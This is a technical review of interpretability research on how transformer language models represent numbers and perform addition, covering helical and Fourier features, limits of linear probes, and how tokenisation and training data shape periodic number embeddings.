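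*Arithmetic in the Wild* supports that expectation. The 28 neurons it identifies in layer 18 of Llama fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle with that period. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's other MLP neurons instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large operands. The 2025 helix lacks periods 20 and 50, which may partly explain its poorer fit in Llama.

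Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, works through 6 + 8. The period-2 group adds 0 and 0, the period-5 group adds 1 and 3, and the period-10 group adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which is 4 on its circle. The same neurons help with calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert the 14 into February.

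That is close to the Clock algorithm, with one small sum per circle. But some of the neurons are also good examples of heuristics. One responds when both inputs are even, and another when one is even and one odd. Without these two, probability shifts from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity. The study also found that, on calendar questions, some neurons read one input through the gate and the other through the second branch, which is the arrangement needed to compute a product. In plain addition, all 28 neurons read both operands through both branches, so even here no one has traced the identities term by term. Goodfire calls its account incomplete because steering required such enlarged circles.

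In November 2026, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues studied the same three models and operand range in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They examined only the vector at the equals sign, for sums and products that the models got right. They tested which shape these vectors form for many quantities, such as the operands, the column sums, the carry and the answer's last digit. Shapes scored higher for fitting closely and lower for unnecessary flexibility. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a ribbon, meaning a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles.

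Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix. That seems right, partly because their test did not include the full 2025 formula. The plain helix they tested had only one circle, so a two-circle shape beating it is not evidence against a helix with four. The ribbon is a more substantial correction, because a changing radius means that the circles and the linear term do not simply add up, as the original formula assumes they do.

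Their second finding was that in 81% of the 1,330 cases they could judge, the shape found for one quantity belonged to a related one. For instance, the last digit of 108 follows from the column 5 + 3, so vectors that represent the column sum will also form a circle when researchers sort them by the answer's last digit. No answer digit or carry had a shape of its own. Borrowed shapes still affected the output about as often as the others, but finding a circle for the last digit is poor evidence that the model computes that digit as a separate step.

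The third finding also comes from Llama. For each quantity, the team removed either all the directions a probe could use or only the directions the shape occupies, of which there are at most five. They then averaged the drop in addition accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | All probe directions removed | Only the shape's directions removed | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 15.0 | 70% |
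| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 2.0 | 32% |

The order matches the 2025 results, with Llama last. But removing all the probe directions also hurts Llama least, so it may have the same information at other layers or in other directions. Together with the 28 neurons, this suggests that Llama does use circles to add, but in a more spread-out way than a single helix at one position can capture.

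### Models that read one digit at a time

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test a model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit, but they name such models as a limit of their account. Gemma-2-9B's tokenizer splits 93 into 9 and 3, and they write that the model "must use additional algorithms to collate digit tokens". In the more cautious wording of the blog post, such a model "likely" needs these algorithms to form a single representation of the number.

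A model that reads numbers one digit at a time must do something that GPT-J does not, because no single input vector represents 93. But it need not build a helix for 93. To compute 15 + 93, it could add 5 + 3 and 1 + 9 in separate columns and work out the carry, as people do on paper. It might still use the Clock algorithm within each column, on a circle of ten digits, or not use it at all.

The model's representation of the answer also differs. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it wrote out sums of three ten-digit numbers one digit at a time. Its final-layer vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit it might write next, and each cluster divides into strands according to the carry from the column to the right. Clusters by output digit are expected this close to the output, and the study did not fit a helix. The strands are stronger evidence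 of a difference because they depend on the carry, which the 2025 formula has no term for.

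## What periodic patterns in a short number range can establish

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to GPT-J's number vectors. They took the three short periods from spikes in a Fourier transform of 360 number vectors. When they repeated the transform with 361 numbers, the spike at period 2 disappeared.

One extra vector can't remove a difference between even and odd numbers that runs through the other 360, so its disappearance must come from a change in the measurement rather than in the model. The length of the range therefore affects which periods researchers find, and a spike may be weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

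### One number more

A Fourier transform over N numbers tests only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the range, so the tested periods are N/k, where k is the number of cycles. With 360 numbers, these periods include 2, 5 and 10. With 361 numbers, the tested period closest to 2 is 361/180, or about 2.006, because a wave of period 2 completes 180.5 cycles. *The Sliding Window Discrete Fourier Transform* (Richardson and Eddy, 2018) describes how the strength of a wave that falls between two tested frequencies leaks into all the tested frequencies, with the most going to the nearest ones.

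The size of the effect is easy to work out for a sequence that simply alternates: 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. If N is even, the wave with k = N/2 has the same signs as the sequence. Every product in the sum is then 1, and the magnitude is N. If N is odd, the sum is a geometric series with magnitude

1 / |cos(πk/N)|

For an odd number N of values alternating between 1 and −1, the magnitude of the discrete Fourier transform is largest at k = (N − 1)/2, where it equals 1/sin(π/(2N)), or about 2N/π ≈ 0.64N. For the five numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, the largest magnitude is 3.24, whereas a frequency that matched the pattern exactly would give 5. For 361 numbers, it is about 230 instead of 361.

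The same calculation for the other periods shows why the extra number weakened the period-2 signal most. The table gives the share of a wave's full height remaining at the nearest tested period.

| Period of the wave | Turns in 360 numbers | Height left | Turns in 361 numbers | Height left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 100% | 180.5 | 64% |
| 5 | 72 | 100% | 72.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 36 | 100% | 36.1 | 98% |
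| 100 | 3.6 | about 76% | 3.61 | about 77% |

A tall spike would still be visible after losing a third of its height, so leakage explains a complete disappearance only if GPT-J's period-2 spike did not stand far above its surroundings to begin with. *Periodic power spectrum with applications in detection of latent periodicities in DNA* (2015) describes a case where leakage hid a period. An artificial DNA sequence had a period of 5, but the period no longer showed in the Fourier spectrum after a deletion left the sequence's length no longer a multiple of 5.

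Period 2 can still show up when the number of tokens is odd, though. GPT-2 XL's embeddings show the spike over 521 numbers, but this is a weaker counterexample than the odd count suggests, because the periods Zhou and colleagues used, 520/k, include exactly 2. GPT-J may provide a better one. Its most important neurons respond periodically to the sum a + b, and period 2 is among the most common periods. The possible sums run from 0 to 198, so if the transform covered all of them, it covered 199 values, also an odd number.

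Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge the sensitivity to range length as a limitation and rightly call the Fourier analysis preliminary. They keep period 2 because it also matters in their patching experiments and in what the neurons read.

### A circle that turns only once

With 360 numbers, the transform tested periods of 90 and 120 but none between them, so a wave of period 100 would appear at both. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about long waves, and they based their choice of 100 partly on the decimal system.

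They then fitted the helix to the numbers 0 to 99, where a wave of period 100 makes exactly one turn. A single turn is very hard to distinguish from a bend. Calculated from the formula alone, the sine of period 100 has a correlation of about −0.78 with the number itself. A cubic curve accounts for about 99% of the sine's variation, and a parabola accounts for about 92% of the cosine's. If GPT-J's number vectors lay along a gently curved line, a circle of period 100 would fit them well even though nothing repeated.

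The fitted helix shows a trace of this overlap. Most of its terms point in nearly orthogonal directions. The notable exception is the linear term and the period-100 sine, as one would expect if the regression had to split one slow trend between two similar terms.

Slow waves also appear in data that contain no cycle. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss how PCA of neuroscience signals that merely change smoothly over time or space produces components that look like oscillations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a similar result for language. They assume that how often two words occur together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on how far apart the words are on some scale, such as the number of years between two dates. The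 word vectors then vary as sines and cosines along the scale. This happens for historical years, which do not form a cycle, as well as for months.

Smoothness is a poor explanation for the short periods. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive for cyclic scales, waves get steadily weaker as their periods get shorter, so the formula doesn't predict a peak at 2, 5 or 10. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) makes a similar argument about a model trained on nuclear physics data. The model's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones, and the study argues that such structure goes beyond the phantom oscillations of smooth or noisy data. GPT-J's period-100 circle has no similar feature that distinguishes it from an effect of smoothness. The circles in the helix get roughly larger with period, as they would in smooth data.

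The distances between GPT-J's number vectors don't distinguish a helix from an open curve either, since both could produce them. Across the range from 0 to 99, the distance between two numbers' vectors keeps growing, at a decreasing rate, as the gap between the numbers widens. On a circle alone, 99 would be as close to 0 as 1 is, but the helix also has a linear term that could keep 0 and 99 apart.

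The best evidence for a real period of 100 comes from the sums. They reach 198, almost two full cycles, and 4,950 of the 10,000 operand pairs have a sum of 100 or more. A slow trend fits two cycles poorly, since a cubic accounts for only about 29% of the variation in a sine wave of period 100 over that range, again by calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark decomposed the activity of GPT-J's important neurons, measured before the activation function, as a function of a + b. Period 100 was one of the four most common periods, along with 2, 5 and 10. A Fourier transform over the 199 possible sums would test periods of both 199 and 99.5, so a slow trend would appear mainly at 199 rather than near 100.

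Nikankin and colleagues found a tens-digit neuron in Llama 3 8B whose pattern recurs every 100 numbers, which is related evidence. Period 100 is therefore well supported for sums, at least in GPT-J. For operands it remains a plausible guess, because testing it would require numbers above 99, to see whether GPT-J places 15 and 115 at the same point on the circle.

### The break at 100

When Kantamneni and Tegmark apply PCA to GPT-J's vectors for a range of numbers that extends past 99, the first component rises roughly linearly, with a sharp jump at 100. They infer that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers "in a different space" and conclude that this justifies stopping at 99 and focusing on two-digit addition.

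The jump in the first component shows that the representation changes at 100, but not how much. Suppose GPT-J added the same vector to the representation of every three-digit number to mark its length. The first component would probably jump at 100, since it is the direction of greatest variation, but the line and the circles could continue unchanged in other directions. If GPT-J instead used a new set of circles for three-digit numbers, the first component might look much the same.

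The short waves probably continue above 100, judging by the spikes in the spectrum. Of the 360 numbers in the transform, 260 have three digits, so a wave of period 10 that existed only below 100 would have just 28% of the strength of one that covered the full range. The spectrum averages over all the vector's entries, so it can't show whether the waves continue in the same directions. A more direct test would fit the helix to the numbers below 100 and then patch in its predictions for numbers such as 115.

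A jump also distorts the spectrum. Richardson and Eddy show that a jump, which has no period, gives nonzero strength at every tested frequency. For a jump of height 1 after the first 100 of 360 numbers, the magnitude is about 88 at period 360, 56 at 180, 19 at 120 and 10 at 90, but at most about 1 near period 2. A real wave of height 1 would have a magnitude of 180. A jump can therefore make the longest waves look stronger while barely changing the short ones, which is another reason to trust periods 2, 5 and 10 more than period 100.

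The break at 100 in the operands' vectors is a fair reason to start with two-digit operands. But it also suggests that the account may not extend to three-digit operands, and the restricted experiment doesn't test whether it does. Almost half of the answers have three digits, yet one helix for a + b fits GPT-J's last-token vectors well over the whole range. So the break doesn't seem to prevent the model from using a common representation for two-digit and three-digit answers.

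### What a spike measures

To look for period 2, a researcher can average the vectors of all even numbers, average those of all odd numbers, and compare the two averages. This works whether the range has 360 numbers or 361. When the range length N is even, the strength at period 2 equals the distance between the two averages multiplied by N/2, so the two methods are equivalent.

The same relation holds for other periods. Fu and colleagues define Φ(T) as the total squared strength at period T and its fractions, which for T = 10 are the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If T divides N, then

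Φ(T)/N = (1/T) Σ ‖μ(r) − μ‖²

Here μ(r) is the average vector of all numbers that leave remainder r when divided by T, μ is the average of all the vectors, and the sum runs over the T remainders. The formula uses a transform scaled by 1/√N. The strength depends only on the average for each remainder, and these averages can differ even when vectors for different remainders are thoroughly mixed.

Fu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about linear probes, which separate groups with straight boundaries. It has two parts:

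- If Φ(T) is zero, no linear probe can identify n mod T better than chance.
- However large Φ(T) is, there are number vectors for which no linear probe beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

A spike is thus necessary for linear separability but not sufficient. For the second part, they build an example in which each number's vector is a single value. They write n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n, and set

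e(n) = A·r + B·m

A determines how far apart the group averages are, and B determines how much members of the same group differ from each other. The table uses T = 5, the numbers 0 to 24, and A = 10, with a small and a large B chosen for illustration.

| Remainder | Values if B = 1 | Values if B = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 45, 90, 135, 180 |
| 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10, 55, 100, 145, 190 |
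| 2 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 20, 65, 110, 155, 200 |
| 3 | 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 | 30, 75, 120, 165, 210 |
| 4 | 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 | 40, 85, 130, 175, 220 |

In both columns the group averages are 10 apart, so Φ(5) is the same. With B = 1, four boundaries separate the groups perfectly. With B = 45, the remainders cycle through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most five intervals, one for each remainder, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right. Longer ranges bring this limit closer to chance, and for T = 10 and 1,000 numbers it is 10.9%.

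The example proves the second part as stated, but it is less convincing about spikes a researcher would notice. Fu and colleagues define a spike as a peak relative to neighbouring frequencies, while the theorem concerns total strength. With B = 45, the peak at period 5 is only about 1.1 times as high as its immediate neighbours. With B = 50, the values become 10n, an ordinary number line, and the peak no longer stands out from its neighbours, even though Φ(5) hasn't changed.

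The first part also needs a qualification, because a linear probe can classify parity better than chance even when Φ(2) is zero. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the value 0. Both groups average zero, so Φ(2) is zero, yet a boundary at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. Perfect separation does require different averages. A zero Φ(2) does imply chance performance for probes that rely on averages and for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use as their linear probe.

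### Spikes in word counts and in an LSTM

Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokeniser, and compared their embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999. The networks included a transformer with about 300 million parameters and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it.

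The transformer's and the LSTM's embeddings both had clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. A linear probe recovered the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a Cohen's kappa of 85%. The probe stayed near chance for the LSTM, even though the LSTM's total strength at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. In the LSTM's embeddings, numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the directions carrying the periodic signal that the groups for different digits overlapped.

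A 12-layer LSTM failed in the same way as a 4-layer one, so a lack of layers was not the cause. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised kappa to 39% for the last digit and 85% for parity. The architecture therefore affects whether a model turns periodic patterns into something a probe can read.

Spikes at the same periods appear without a model. Fu and colleagues found them by counting how often each number occurs in the training text and applying the transform to the counts. The spikes presumably arise because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours. A probe could not recover any of the tested residues from a number's count, which is a single value reflecting how common the number is.

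### Scrambling the numbers in the training text

To find out where the two kinds of structure come from, the team trained more transformers on altered versions of the text. In one version, Unigram Replace, they swapped every number token for a random one, drawn according to how common each number is in the corpus. A sentence about a 30-day month might now mention a 7-day or a 412-day month. The model can still learn that 30 is common and 412 is rare, but not which contexts either number normally appears in. Its embeddings had nearly the same spikes as before, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

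Swap Numbers is less drastic. It keeps the words of each text in place but replaces the numbers with a run of consecutive number tokens from other documents. The new numbers are still in a natural order, but they no longer fit the words around them. Kappa for the last digit dropped from 85.4% to 28.8%, equivalent to a drop in the probe's accuracy from about 87% to 36%.

In the other conditions, the text stayed the same and the team restricted how much of it the model could use at once.

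| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 number tokens visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 number tokens visible together | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number token visible | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8% |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

The spikes remained in every condition. Token frequencies alone are enough to produce them, whereas readable residues depend on the context in which numbers appear. The surrounding words seem to contribute, since a model that never saw two number tokens together still reached a kappa of 45%. Other numbers also contribute, since kappa rose to 77.2% when up to eight number tokens could interact.

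The difference may also matter for arithmetic. When the team fine-tuned both models on 6-digit and 9-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained with Unigram Replace. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of readable residues, because random replacement also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text.

### Which earlier results still hold

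Fu and colleagues say that inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra is unreliable, and they cite the 2024 addition study, whose four authors are all among them, as an example. The criticism applies most directly to the spectra of GPT-2 XL, RoBERTa and Phi-2 embeddings. How often numbers appear in text could produce the spikes in these spectra even in a model that has learned nothing about last digits. The logit spectra of GPT-J and Phi-2 have a similar weakness.

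The earlier conclusion was right for GPT-2 XL. Linear probes on its embeddings reach a kappa of 99.8% for parity, 98.4% for remainders after division by 5 and 99.4% for the last digit. Fu and colleagues did not include GPT-J or RoBERTa among the eight pretrained models they probed this way, so it remains an assumption that spikes imply readable residues in those two models, though the helix experiments support this for GPT-J.

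Spectra can also understate what a model represents. In Llama 3 8B, a probe recovers remainders after division by 3 almost perfectly, with a kappa of 99.8%. A Fourier transform over 1,000 numbers includes periods 2, 5 and 10 exactly, but its closest period to 3 is 1000/333, where a period-3 wave appears at only about 83% of its full height. The usual range of 0 to 999 therefore slightly favours the decimal periods that researchers expect to find.

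The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch has no visible spikes, which is still evidence against readable residues but doesn't rule them out. The theorem applies only when the wave's strength is exactly zero, and even a weak wave could separate the groups if the members of each group hardly varied in its direction.

The causal experiments don't depend on how a spike is interpreted. Zhou and colleagues' filters in GPT-2 XL and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix patching in GPT-J changed the answers in the expected ways, so these models used the filtered or patched information, however it arose during training.

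These experiments give stronger evidence for the short periods than for the long one. In Pythia, the best single-circle helix had period 100, so the information in that circle is clearly useful for addition. But in a patching experiment with operands from 0 to 99, a suitably bent line would carry nearly the same information as the circle.

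## 2026: learning addition when numbers take one token or several

The waves in GPT-2 XL and the circles in GPT-J formed while those models learned from ordinary text with a fixed tokeniser. Two experiments from 2026 instead trained transformers from scratch, only on addition, and varied how the numbers were split into tokens. Fu and colleagues compared sums of long numbers with sums in which every number was a single token. Baeumel and colleagues gave small models one kind of token for the operands and another for the answer.

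### Nine-digit sums and three-digit sums

Fu's group used the same transformer of about 300 million parameters as in its experiments on web text. The model started from random weights, trained only on examples of the form a + b = c, and was scored only on the answer. In the nine-digit condition, each operand had one to nine digits, so most operands took two or three tokens of up to three digits each. In the three-digit condition, every operand and every sum was at most 999 and took one token. Each condition had four runs, with two random seeds for each of two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training), the standard AdamW and the newer Muon.

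The nine-digit models learned smoothly and got nearly all the test sums right. With both optimisers, their embeddings had sharp Fourier spikes, and linear probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Training on addition alone gave a cleaner result than training on text, where kappa for the last digit had reached 85%.

The three-digit models had no such common outcome. Under Muon, the spikes fell at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With one seed, the AdamW model first learned the training sums and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly improved on sums it had not seen, a delayed jump called grokking. With the other seed, it never fully learned even the training sums. Linear probes stayed near chance throughout, so at least one model learned to add unseen pairs without residues that a linear probe could read from its embeddings.

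Fu and colleagues also used a circular probe, which projects each number's vector onto a circle and picks the nearest of ten evenly spaced directions. The probe correctly identified the last digit of 84% of the test numbers in a nine-digit model and 11% in a three-digit model. Guessing gives 10%.

### Why a carry favours periods 2, 5 and 10

Consider 347,612 + 208,795 = 556,407, with each number split into two tokens of three digits. The second token of the answer comes from 612 + 795 = 1,407. The model writes 407 and carries 1, so the first token is 347 + 208 + 1 = 556. Each output token is therefore a sum that starts again from 0 at 1,000:

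c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Here a and b are the operand tokens in the same place, and the carry is 0 or 1.

The step from 1,407 to 407 determines which waves are useful. The model has to choose the token 407, so adding the remainders of 612 and 795 should give the remainder of 407.

| Period | Remainder of 612 | Remainder of 795 | Their sum on the circle | Remainder of 407 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
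| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 give the right remainder because they divide 1,000, while periods 3 and 7 do not and fail whenever the sum passes 1,000. A single-token sum such as 612 + 295 = 907 stays below 1,000, so every period works equally well. The model can use period 3 or 7, or estimate the size of the answer without waves. Fu's group points out that such sums are the same mod 1000 and mod 1111.

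These models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn vectors into logits, so whatever helps the model output 407 also shapes the vector for 407 as an input.

The formula assumes that tokens line up with place value, which is not always true. Llama 3's tokeniser, which the group used for its text models, splits numbers from the left. In 847,612 + 208,795 = 1,056,407, it would split the answer into 105, 640 and 7, and only the 7 is a sum of digits in a single column. If the addition data were split this way, the formula would fit only a minority of the sums. But the last token would still contain the last one, two or three digits of the answer, which repeat every 10, 100 or 1,000, so periods 2, 5 and 10 would be useful in every case.

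### Repeated sums and rare tokens

The two conditions also differ in how often the training sums repeat. Only 500,500 three-digit sums are permitted, so 3 billion tokens of training cover each one roughly 1,000 times. The same number of tokens covers a few hundred million nine-digit sums, most of which appear once. By a rough count, an average number token occurs between one and three million times in either condition, but in the three-digit condition nearly all of these occurrences are in repeated sums. For example, 612 as a first operand can only appear with the 388 numbers from 0 to 387, and a large model can easily memorise those sums.

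A second comparison, on six-digit addition, avoids the repetition. The group trained models with two tokenisers, one that splits the numbers into three-digit tokens and one that keeps most of them whole. The model with three-digit tokens developed the usual spikes and readable residues, and the other developed neither. There are about a trillion pairs of numbers below one million, so this failure can't come from seeing the same few sums repeatedly.

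However, it could come from rare tokens. A tokeniser that keeps six-digit numbers whole needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, and a typical sum contains three number tokens instead of six. Each token therefore appears about 2,000 times less often per sum, so the model has far fewer chances to learn its vector. Neither comparison changes only the number of tokens.

The best reason to accept the explanation based on carries comes from older experiments. Fu and colleagues contrast their three-digit models with small transformers trained on addition mod 113, which do arrange numbers in circles. Each number in those experiments is a single token, and training repeats the 12,769 possible pairs many times. Single tokens and heavy repetition evidently don't prevent circles when sums wrap around to 0. A direct test would train the three-digit models on problems such as 612 + 795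 = 407, where the carry into the thousands is dropped.

### Addition in base 15 and base 16

If the periods come from the way numbers are written, another base should produce other periods. The group trained models on six-digit sums in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes perfectly read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. This is strong evidence that periods 2, 5 and 10 come from decimal notation rather than from addition itself.

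The base 16 results do not fit the argument about carries. A carry in base 16 also makes each column start again from 0. For example, adding the hexadecimal digits 9 and C (12) gives 21, which the model has to write as 5 with a carry of 1. This step preserves parity, since 21 and 5 are both odd, and it also preserves remainders after division by 4 and 8. The argument therefore predicts spikes at periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance.

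Fu's group explains the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. A base-10 digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, which have no common factor, so the model can solve two small problems and combine the answers. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split like this. If this explanation is right, multi-token addition alone is not enough to produce periodic embeddings. The explanation also rests on a single base that failed. Bases 12 and 14, which can be split, and bases 8 and 9, which can't, would be a much better test.

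### Pretraining and the 2024 conclusion

Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2024 that pretraining is crucial for addition with Fourier features, because GPT-2 XL developed no short-period Fourier features when they trained it from scratch on sums up to 520. The nine-digit models are a counterexample to the general claim, because they were never trained on English text and their embeddings still have the same periods as those of pretrained models.

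The original measurements still hold. The three-digit models effectively repeat the 2024 experiment with a larger range of sums and a different transformer, and they too failed to develop the decimal periods. But the scope of the conclusion now depends on how numbers are tokenized. When every number is one token, addition gives the model no particular reason to discover last digits, though it can learn them from pretraining on text. It can also learn them from addition when numbers take several tokens.

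In 2024, Zhou and colleagues showed that their fine-tuned GPT-2 XL used periodic components to add, by filtering them out and measuring how much worse the model performed. Whether the nine-digit models do the same remains untested. The 2026 evidence, which comes from spectra and probes of their embeddings, shows that periodic number vectors can form without training on text, but not that the models use them to add.

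Keeping numbers whole doesn't prevent a model from learning to add, either. *FoNE* (Zhou et al., 2026), the follow-up study that built Fourier features into number embeddings, represents each number as one token whose digits are easy to recover. On six-digit addition, models with these embeddings needed 64 times less data to reach 99% accuracy than models with ordinary subword or digit tokens. A 38-million-parameter model trained from scratch also beat a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Single tokens seem to hinder learning mainly when the model has to learn from data which numbers end in the same digit.

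### Separate tokens for the operands and the answer

An ordinary language model uses the same tokeniser for operands and answers, so changing how the operands are split also changes how the answer is split. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model might receive 347 and 231 as single tokens and write 578 digit by digit, or receive six separate digits and write 578 as a single token. With the two cases in which operands and answer are split the same way, this gives four conditions.

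They expect the answer's tokenization to matter more because training scores a model on one output token at a time. A model that writes 578 as one token has to choose among 1,000 numbers in a single pass. If it writes 577 instead, the training signal doesn't reflect that two of the three digits were right. A model that writes one digit at a time makes three choices among ten, each scored separately. Random guessing produces the full answer one time in 1,000 in both cases, but the digit model also gets credit for partly correct answers.

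The models were tiny transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They all trained on three-digit sums with answers up to 999, the same set as in the three-digit condition of the other study. Every condition used the same kind of data and the same number of training steps, which removes the difference in repetition between long and short sums. For each condition, the team tried 18 combinations of training settings with ten random seeds each, for a total of 180 runs.

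In the main experiment, the team reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes digits then starts with the units, as people do on paper, and never needs a carry from a column it has not yet written. The team repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. The table gives average accuracy on 500 held-out sums for the best checkpoints (saved versions of the models), with five per condition for reversed digits and four for normal order.

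| Operands | Answer | Reversed digits | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.899 |

### Whether the answer's tokens matter most

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the differences in performance come from how the output is tokenized, and that input tokenization hardly matters. Their learning curves support this. With well-chosen settings, models that wrote answers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however the operands were tokenized, while models that wrote each answer as a single token were less reliable.

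The accuracies for reversed digits show a different pattern. When the answer is a whole number, accuracy is 0.989 with operands in digits and 0.853 with whole-number operands. Changing the operands from digits to whole numbers therefore lowers accuracy by 13.6 percentage points when the answer is a whole number, but by only 1.4 points when it is in digits. Changing the answer in the same way lowers accuracy by 13.3 points when the operands are whole numbers and by 1.1 points when they are in digits. By this measure, the operands and the answer matter about equally, and accuracy drops substantially only when both are whole numbers.

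Random variation probably doesn't explain the gap. The worst of the five checkpoints with digit operands and whole-number answers scored 0.968, while the best checkpoint with whole numbers throughout scored 0.894.

The results in normal order fit the team's claim better. Changing the answer to a whole number lowers the average by 4 or 10 points, while changing the operands lowers it by 0 or 6. These smaller differences should be read with some caution, because the bottom row of the table gives two results for the same problem. When every number is one token, reversing its digits only gives an arbitrary vocabulary entry another name. The average in that row still moves from 0.853 to 0.899, which suggests that the choice of seeds and settings can shift a result by 4 or 5 points.

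The learning curves show how reliably a model learns, while the table shows how well the best of many runs can do. Together they suggest that digit answers make learning more reliable, but that digits on either side of the equation are enough for the best runs to reach high accuracy.

The errors help explain why. With reversed digits, and with both the operands and the answer written as whole numbers, the models got the hundreds digit right 96.4% of the time, the tens digit 92.2% and the units digit only 85.7%. Almost every wrong answer had the wrong units digit. When only the operands were split into digits, the units digit was right 99.8% of the time. The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch had a similar weakness.

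If the operands are split into digits, the model receives their last digits directly. If the answer is written in digits, starting with the units, the model must first produce (a + b) mod 10, so it must learn which whole-number tokens end in the same digit. The carry in nine-digit sums creates the same kind of pressure. When the operands and the answer are all whole-number tokens, the task neither supplies the last digits nor creates this pressure.

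A circular probe gives the same result. It could read the expected answer digits from the vector at the equals sign in three of the four conditions, and failed only with single-token numbers on both sides of the equation. Baeumel's group suggests that those models encode the digits in some other way, since they still answer most sums correctly. GPT-J also has single-token numbers on both sides in the 2025 helix experiments, yet it arranges them in circles. Given the training experiments, those circles probably owe more to pretraining than to the single-token sums used to study them.

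### Model size

Large output tokens may hurt a model with 3.4 million parameters in a way that they don't hurt a bigger one. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already varied the sizes of input and output tokens separately, using artificial text built from three distinct characters by a fixed grammar. A model could read single characters or groups of three, and it could predict the next character alone or the next three together.

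Groups of three in the input helped models of every size. Groups of three in the output helped a model with 85 million parameters but harmed one with 2.4 million. Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger output vocabulary makes the prediction task more detailed, which can help a large model but be too hard for a small one. This supports the view that output tokens change the task, but also suggests that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model.

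The input result is harder to compare with the addition experiment, where encoding an operand as a single token replaces three positions with one. In the artificial text, each position kept its own token and also included the two characters before it, so the model lost no positions.

A larger model alone probably doesn't make learning reliable when numbers are single tokens on both sides. Fu and colleagues trained three-digit models about a hundred times larger than Baeumel's on the same sums, and the results still depended on the seed. Nobody has yet tested the two mixed conditions at that size, so it is unknown whether splitting numbers into digits on one side is still enough.

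### How much of the answer is present before the first digit

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the vector at the equals sign, before the model starts its answer. They expected a model to compute little beyond what it needs for the next token. With reversed digits, the results fit this well. In models with single-token answers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although the units were harder to read when the operands were also single tokens. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, the probes could read the units, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed at or near chance.

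In normal order, the model has to find the carry into the first digit's column before it writes that digit. For 347 + 285 = 632, the hundreds column gives 3 + 2 = 5, and the model needs the carry from 47 + 85 to get 6. Training still scores it only on the 6 at that point. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could read the later digits from the last layer of models that write digits, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

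| Operands | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, normal | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The second digit becomes easier to read than the third, as one would expect if the model computes later digits to work out the carry. The units affect the hundreds only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, so a model needs to compute one column ahead fairly often but two columns ahead only rarely.

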